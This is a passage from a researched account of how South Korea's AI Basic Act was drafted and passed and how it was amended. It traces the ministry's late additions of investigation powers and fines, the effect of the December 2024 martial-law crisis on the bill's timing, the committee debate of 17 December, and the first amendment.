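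The new name changed less than this suggests, because the Act's definition still mentions risk. It covers systems in listed fields that may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A voice model does not clearly belong to any of those fields, so the category might not help the celebrity. The separate definition of affected persons comes closer to what Lee wanted, since Article 3 gives those people the right to an explanation.

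### How the duties came to carry a fine

None of the eleven bills penalised companies for neglecting their duties on high-risk AI. Kwon's bill had penalties for breaking its prohibition, and two others had penalties to protect the name of a proposed AI policy centre. Three bills let the science minister recommend that a company comply. The four groups thought companies would feel no pressure to meet duties that were vague and carried no penalty, and wanted the Assembly to make the duties more specific and add penalties.

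Asia Economy reported that MSIT added Article 40, which lets the science minister investigate AI companies, on the day of the subcommittee meeting. The ministry told members that the article was for cases such as deepfake crimes, and the subcommittee passed it without much discussion.

Under Article 40, the minister can investigate after finding or suspecting a breach, or after receiving a report or complaint. Officials can demand documents, enter a company's offices and inspect its records. Investigations can cover the labelling of AI-generated output, the safety duties for systems above the compute threshold and the duties for high-impact AI. If officials confirm a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

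Article 43 sets fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars at the time, for three failures:

- not telling users beforehand that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI
- not appointing a domestic agent, where a foreign company is large enough to need one
- disobeying an order under Article 40

A company that leaves a hiring system without human supervision can therefore be fined only if the minister investigates and issues an order and the company ignores it. The maximum fine is far below the EU's penalties for prohibited AI, which reach 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

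An unnamed member of a legislator's staff told Asia Economy that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted. The provision requires a suspected breach, a report or a complaint, but a complaint is easy to make. The provision also covers much more than deepfakes. MSIT's explanation fits the labelling rules, but not the power to check how a hospital or lender manages its AI.

It is unclear why the ministry changed its mind. According to the four groups, it was still saying three weeks earlier that penalties needed a social consensus. It may have been responding to the groups' criticism or to public alarm about deepfakes. The origin of Article 43 is also undocumented, but at least its fine for disobeying an order must have been written with Article 40 in mind.

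### What MSIT supplied

Article 40 is the only provision that a contemporary news report directly attributes to MSIT. The evidence that the ministry had a larger role mainly concerns Jeong Jeom-sik's bill. Chang and colleagues describe the bill as in effect the government and ruling party's proposal, and report that every People Power Party member signed it. It omitted the "permit first" clause, as MSIT had promised after removing the clause from its own revision of the lapsed text. Chang and colleagues found that the rest of the bill differed little from the 2023 merged text.

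They campaigned against the bill, so their description of it is not neutral, but the texts support it. The Act's Korean title is the title of Jeong's bill with the word for "framework" added. The Act also includes the compute threshold, which, of the eleven bills, only Jeong's contained, and the safety institute, which was in both Jeong's and Ahn's bills and which MSIT was already preparing to open in November. Jeong's bill was probably the main basis of the merger, and MSIT probably had a large part in writing it. This evidence does not show which articles ministry officials drafted.

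MSIT's press release of 26 December divided the Act into three parts: institutions for promoting AI, support for the industry, and trust in high-impact and generative AI. The order matches the ministry's priorities during the negotiations. The ministry accepted duties on companies but resisted the means to enforce them until the day of the subcommittee meeting. Under all eleven bills, MSIT would be the responsible ministry. The four groups wanted an independent regulator because MSIT had mainly been interested in promoting the industry.

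At least one late addition to the merged text, an exemption for AI used for defence or national security, came from elsewhere in the government. Chang and colleagues attribute it to a request from the National Intelligence Service. Some of the earlier bills had only given priority to separate laws on military AI. The government and the Assembly said that another law should cover such systems, but the exemption applied even if no such law was passed.

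## From martial law to the vote of 26 December 2024

The plenary of 28 November ended without a vote on the merged AI bill. Late in the evening of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. National Assembly members voted within hours to end it, and Yoon lifted it before morning. A first motion to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December, when most People Power Party members stayed away, and a second passed on 14 December. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the AI bill on 17 December, and the plenary passed it on 26 December.

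### Whether the turmoil delayed the bill

Asia Economy (also published as Asia Business Daily) blamed martial law for the delay. Its 11 December article, *AI Basic Act Must Be Passed Quickly for Korea* (2024), described the bill as stalled and its passage that year as uncertain. The same day, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that the procedure was almost complete and that the bill would be settled soon after the Legislation and Judiciary Committee dealt with it.

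Martial law appears to explain only part of the gap, based on the Assembly's provisional schedule, which Shin & Kim prints in its weekly bulletin. Five issues cover the period.

| Week beginning | Legislation and Judiciary Committee | Plenary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 November | 27 November, including other committees' bills | 28 November |
| 2 December | 3, 5 and 6 December, for audit requests and its own bills | 2 and 4 December |
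| 9 December | 9 December, bill review | 10 December |
| 16 December | None listed | None listed |
| 23 December | 24 December, bill review | None listed |

The Science and ICT committee voted on the bill on 26 November, one day before the 27 November session that Shin & Kim list as covering other committees' bills. The five-day wait ran until 1 December, so the bill could have reached the 28 November plenary only if the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had voted to treat it as urgent.

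Shin & Kim published the next schedule on 2 December, the day before martial law. It listed two plenary sessions, but the Legislation and Judiciary Committee planned to spend the week on audit requests and bills in its own field. Unless the committee had changed its plans, the AI bill could not have passed at either session, even without martial law.

The bill's first realistic opening was 9 December, for which Shin & Kim (2024) list a bill review by the full committee, with a plenary the next day. The turmoil plausibly caused the bill to miss this opening, since the first impeachment motion had failed two days earlier and members were preparing for another. If the bill would otherwise have passed on 10 December, the crisis delayed it by sixteen days. That is an upper limit, since the schedule does not name the bills that the committee meant to review.

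After the impeachment, the parties seem to have arranged sessions at short notice. Shin & Kim's schedule for the week of 17 December omits that day's session, and the following issue omits the 26 December plenary. On 17 December, Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* gave 30 December as the expected date of the final vote. The bill passed four days earlier, on 26 December. On 26 November, a week before martial law, the MLex journalist Choonsik Yoo had predicted that it would pass by the end of the year.

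### The debate of 17 December

Members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee agreed that the bill should pass quickly, but they and a culture ministry official objected to three parts of it, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports.

Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to the exemption for defence and national security because Article 4 left its details to a presidential decree, which Kim said amounted to excluding everything. Kim said that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during "the recent insurrection" and that AI could be used in the same way. Kim asked whether anyone had considered safeguards against that.

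The minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the bill should go ahead as a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a new law on defence if needed. Kim then suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI, which would have brought it under the Act's main duties. Yoo again said that matters needing their own law should get one later.

Kim had a good point about the decree, because the government writes presidential decrees without a vote in the Assembly. The executive, whose head had just imposed martial law, would decide which of its own systems escaped the Act. The minister's reply addressed neither this nor the question about safeguards. But removing the exemption would have done little to protect a lawmaker whom the army wanted to find, because the Act prohibits no use of AI and its main duties fall on companies that develop or supply it. Protection against that kind of surveillance would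 have to come mostly from criminal and privacy law.

Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to Article 40, which lets MSIT investigate companies. Park said that the power was new in the committee alternative and that adding material absent from the original text was not a desirable way to legislate. Asia Business Daily does not report a reply.

Park was right that MSIT's clause had arrived late. Adding it broke no rule, but a clause that first appears in a committee alternative misses the public comment stage. The companies that MSIT would be able to investigate had little chance to respond before the Science and ICT committee voted five days later.

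The third objection came from inside the government. Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the copyright bureau at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, asked the committee to add a paragraph to the article on transparency that would have required disclosure of the data used to train generative AI. Jeong stressed that the ministry wanted only a list. Even a list would have helped writers and musicians, who can hardly ask for payment if they do not know that a company has used their work.

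Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the request unacceptable. Kim argued that the bill already deferred to other statutes that contained special provisions, so it did not need a new one. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, added that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and by then also acting president, had settled the matter that morning. Yoo had been told that the culture ministry's opinion had been dealt with, and said Jeong seemed not to have followed the proper hierarchy.

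The government had therefore overruled the culture ministry before the committee discussed its request. Kim Hyun's argument is not convincing by itself, because a clause that gives way to other statutes creates no duty to disclose and helps only if another statute contains one. Six months later, Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *AI-data disclosure needed, but how to enforce it undecided* that the ministry still wanted binding requirements for developers of large language models but had not decided whether to seek a change in the law.

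### Which objections belonged in that committee

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee may review only the "system" and wording of another committee's bill. System review includes checking constitutionality, and the constitution requires a statute to define the scope of whatever it delegates to a presidential decree, so Kim Yong-min's complaint about the decree falls within that limit. The proposal to classify defence AI as high-impact goes further, because it would have changed whom the law regulated.

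It is harder to tell whether Park's objection fell within the committee's remit. How a clause entered a bill is not a question of system or wording, but in Asia Business Daily's English version, Park says that the investigation power is not present in "existing laws". If Park meant other statutes rather than the earlier bills, the comparison was within the committee's remit. The next sentence is about the original text, which makes that reading less likely.

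The culture ministry's request was the most clearly substantive, since it would have put a new duty on companies. Kim Hyun's answer instead addressed how the bill fitted with other statutes, which is what the committee exists to check.

Yoo Sang-im's appeal to later laws was more reasonable than it first sounds, because the committee had no authority to write rules for military AI or training data, and any such rules had to come from elsewhere. It was much weaker as an answer on the merits, because nothing obliged the government or the Assembly to produce those laws. In the meantime, the exemption would apply and developers would not have to disclose their training data.

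### The plenary vote

On 26 December, 264 members were present. According to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*, 260 voted for the bill, one voted against and three abstained. The newspaper doesn't name the four who did not support it or give their reasons. The People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats, leaving 192 outside the party, so at least 68 of its members must have voted in favour.

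The plenary also repealed the 2014 law limiting mobile phone subsidies. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee had approved the repeal on 17 December, alongside the AI bill.

Four education bills also passed. One classed AI digital textbooks as "educational materials" instead of official textbooks, so each principal would decide whether to adopt them. Another strengthened teachers' authority over pupils, and the remaining two concerned urban campuses and private schools. Two financial bills did not reach the floor, including one that would have doubled the protection for bank deposits to 100 million won.

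### Why the parties agreed

The debate of 17 December on the AI bill followed party lines very little. Three days after the Assembly impeached Yoon, a Democratic member and Yoon's science minister defended the same text against the culture ministry. The sharpest criticism of the investigation power came from the governing party, although its own ministry had asked for that power.

On the day of the vote, Cho In-cheol, a Democratic sponsor of one of the nineteen bills, said one reason for the Act was that countries were competing for future sources of growth while the South Korean government had no legal basis for supporting or regulating the AI industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*. The civil-society groups had disputed the claim that the government had no legal basis for supporting the industry.

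Second, members with AI projects in their home regions had a good reason to vote for the law, regardless of relations between the parties. Cho, for example, represents a district in Gwangju, which had put 426.5 billion won into an AI industrial cluster since 2020 and was planning a further 900 billion won project by 2029. Cho's bill included support for AI clusters and test facilities so that the city's projects could continue without interruption. The Act also provides for AI clusters.

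Industry had few complaints. An unnamed industry official told Asia Business Daily that there was little disagreement because the bill contained only basic content, but that companies would react badly if later policies led to regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, wanted the bill passed quickly, with detailed discussion of copyright, portrait rights and rights over training data to start afterwards, which was close to the minister's position. Postponing the hardest questions made the bill easier for both Assembly members and companies to support.

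Agreement between the parties was not enough to pass a bill in those weeks. Asia Business Daily lists several bills that the Assembly left unfinished although the parties hardly disagreed about them, including bills on offshore wind power, renewable energy and the employment of foreign workers. The AI bill was also backed by a deal between the parties' policy chiefs, and its committee had approved it a week before martial law.

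### Promulgation and the first amendment

On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) said it planned to prepare the decree and guidelines in the first half of 2025. Yoo Sang-im called the law "not the end, but the beginning" and expected it to reduce uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments.

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 without sending the bill back to the Assembly. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, after a one-year grace period.

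By then the Assembly had already amended the Act. The amendment passed on 30 December 2025 and, like the Act, combined several bills, in this case nine. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes its main purpose as giving a legal basis to initiatives the government had announced since the Act's passage. The amendment put the presidential committee's new name, the National AI Strategy Committee, into law and provided for a national AI research institute.

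Most of the other changes extended state support. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* reports that public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI-based products when buying goods and services, and that the amendment provides a basis for exempting them from liability for damage the products cause. It also requires the government to consider the views of disabled and elderly people when making AI policy, and allows financial help for people who cannot afford to use AI.

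Bae Kyung-hoon, who as head of LG AI Research had asked for a minimal law at the 2024 hearing, was now science minister. He praised the amendment as the result of cooperation between the government and the Assembly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) dates the amendment's promulgation to 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. Most of the amendment came into force with the Act, but the provisions on start-ups, public purchasing and help with costs took effect six months later.

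The changes that MLex and Asia Business Daily list do not address any of the objections raised on 17 December. None concerns the defence exemption or MSIT's investigation powers. One provision concerns training data, but it lets the state supply public data to developers and does not require developers to disclose what data they have used.

The culture ministry's request instead became part of a wider dispute over copyright. On 15 January 2026, a week before the Act took effect, the National AI Strategy Committee brought AI companies and copyright holders together for two hours. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*, the two sides still disagreed about using copyrighted works as training data, and the government planned to revise the Copyright Act by the second quarter of the year.
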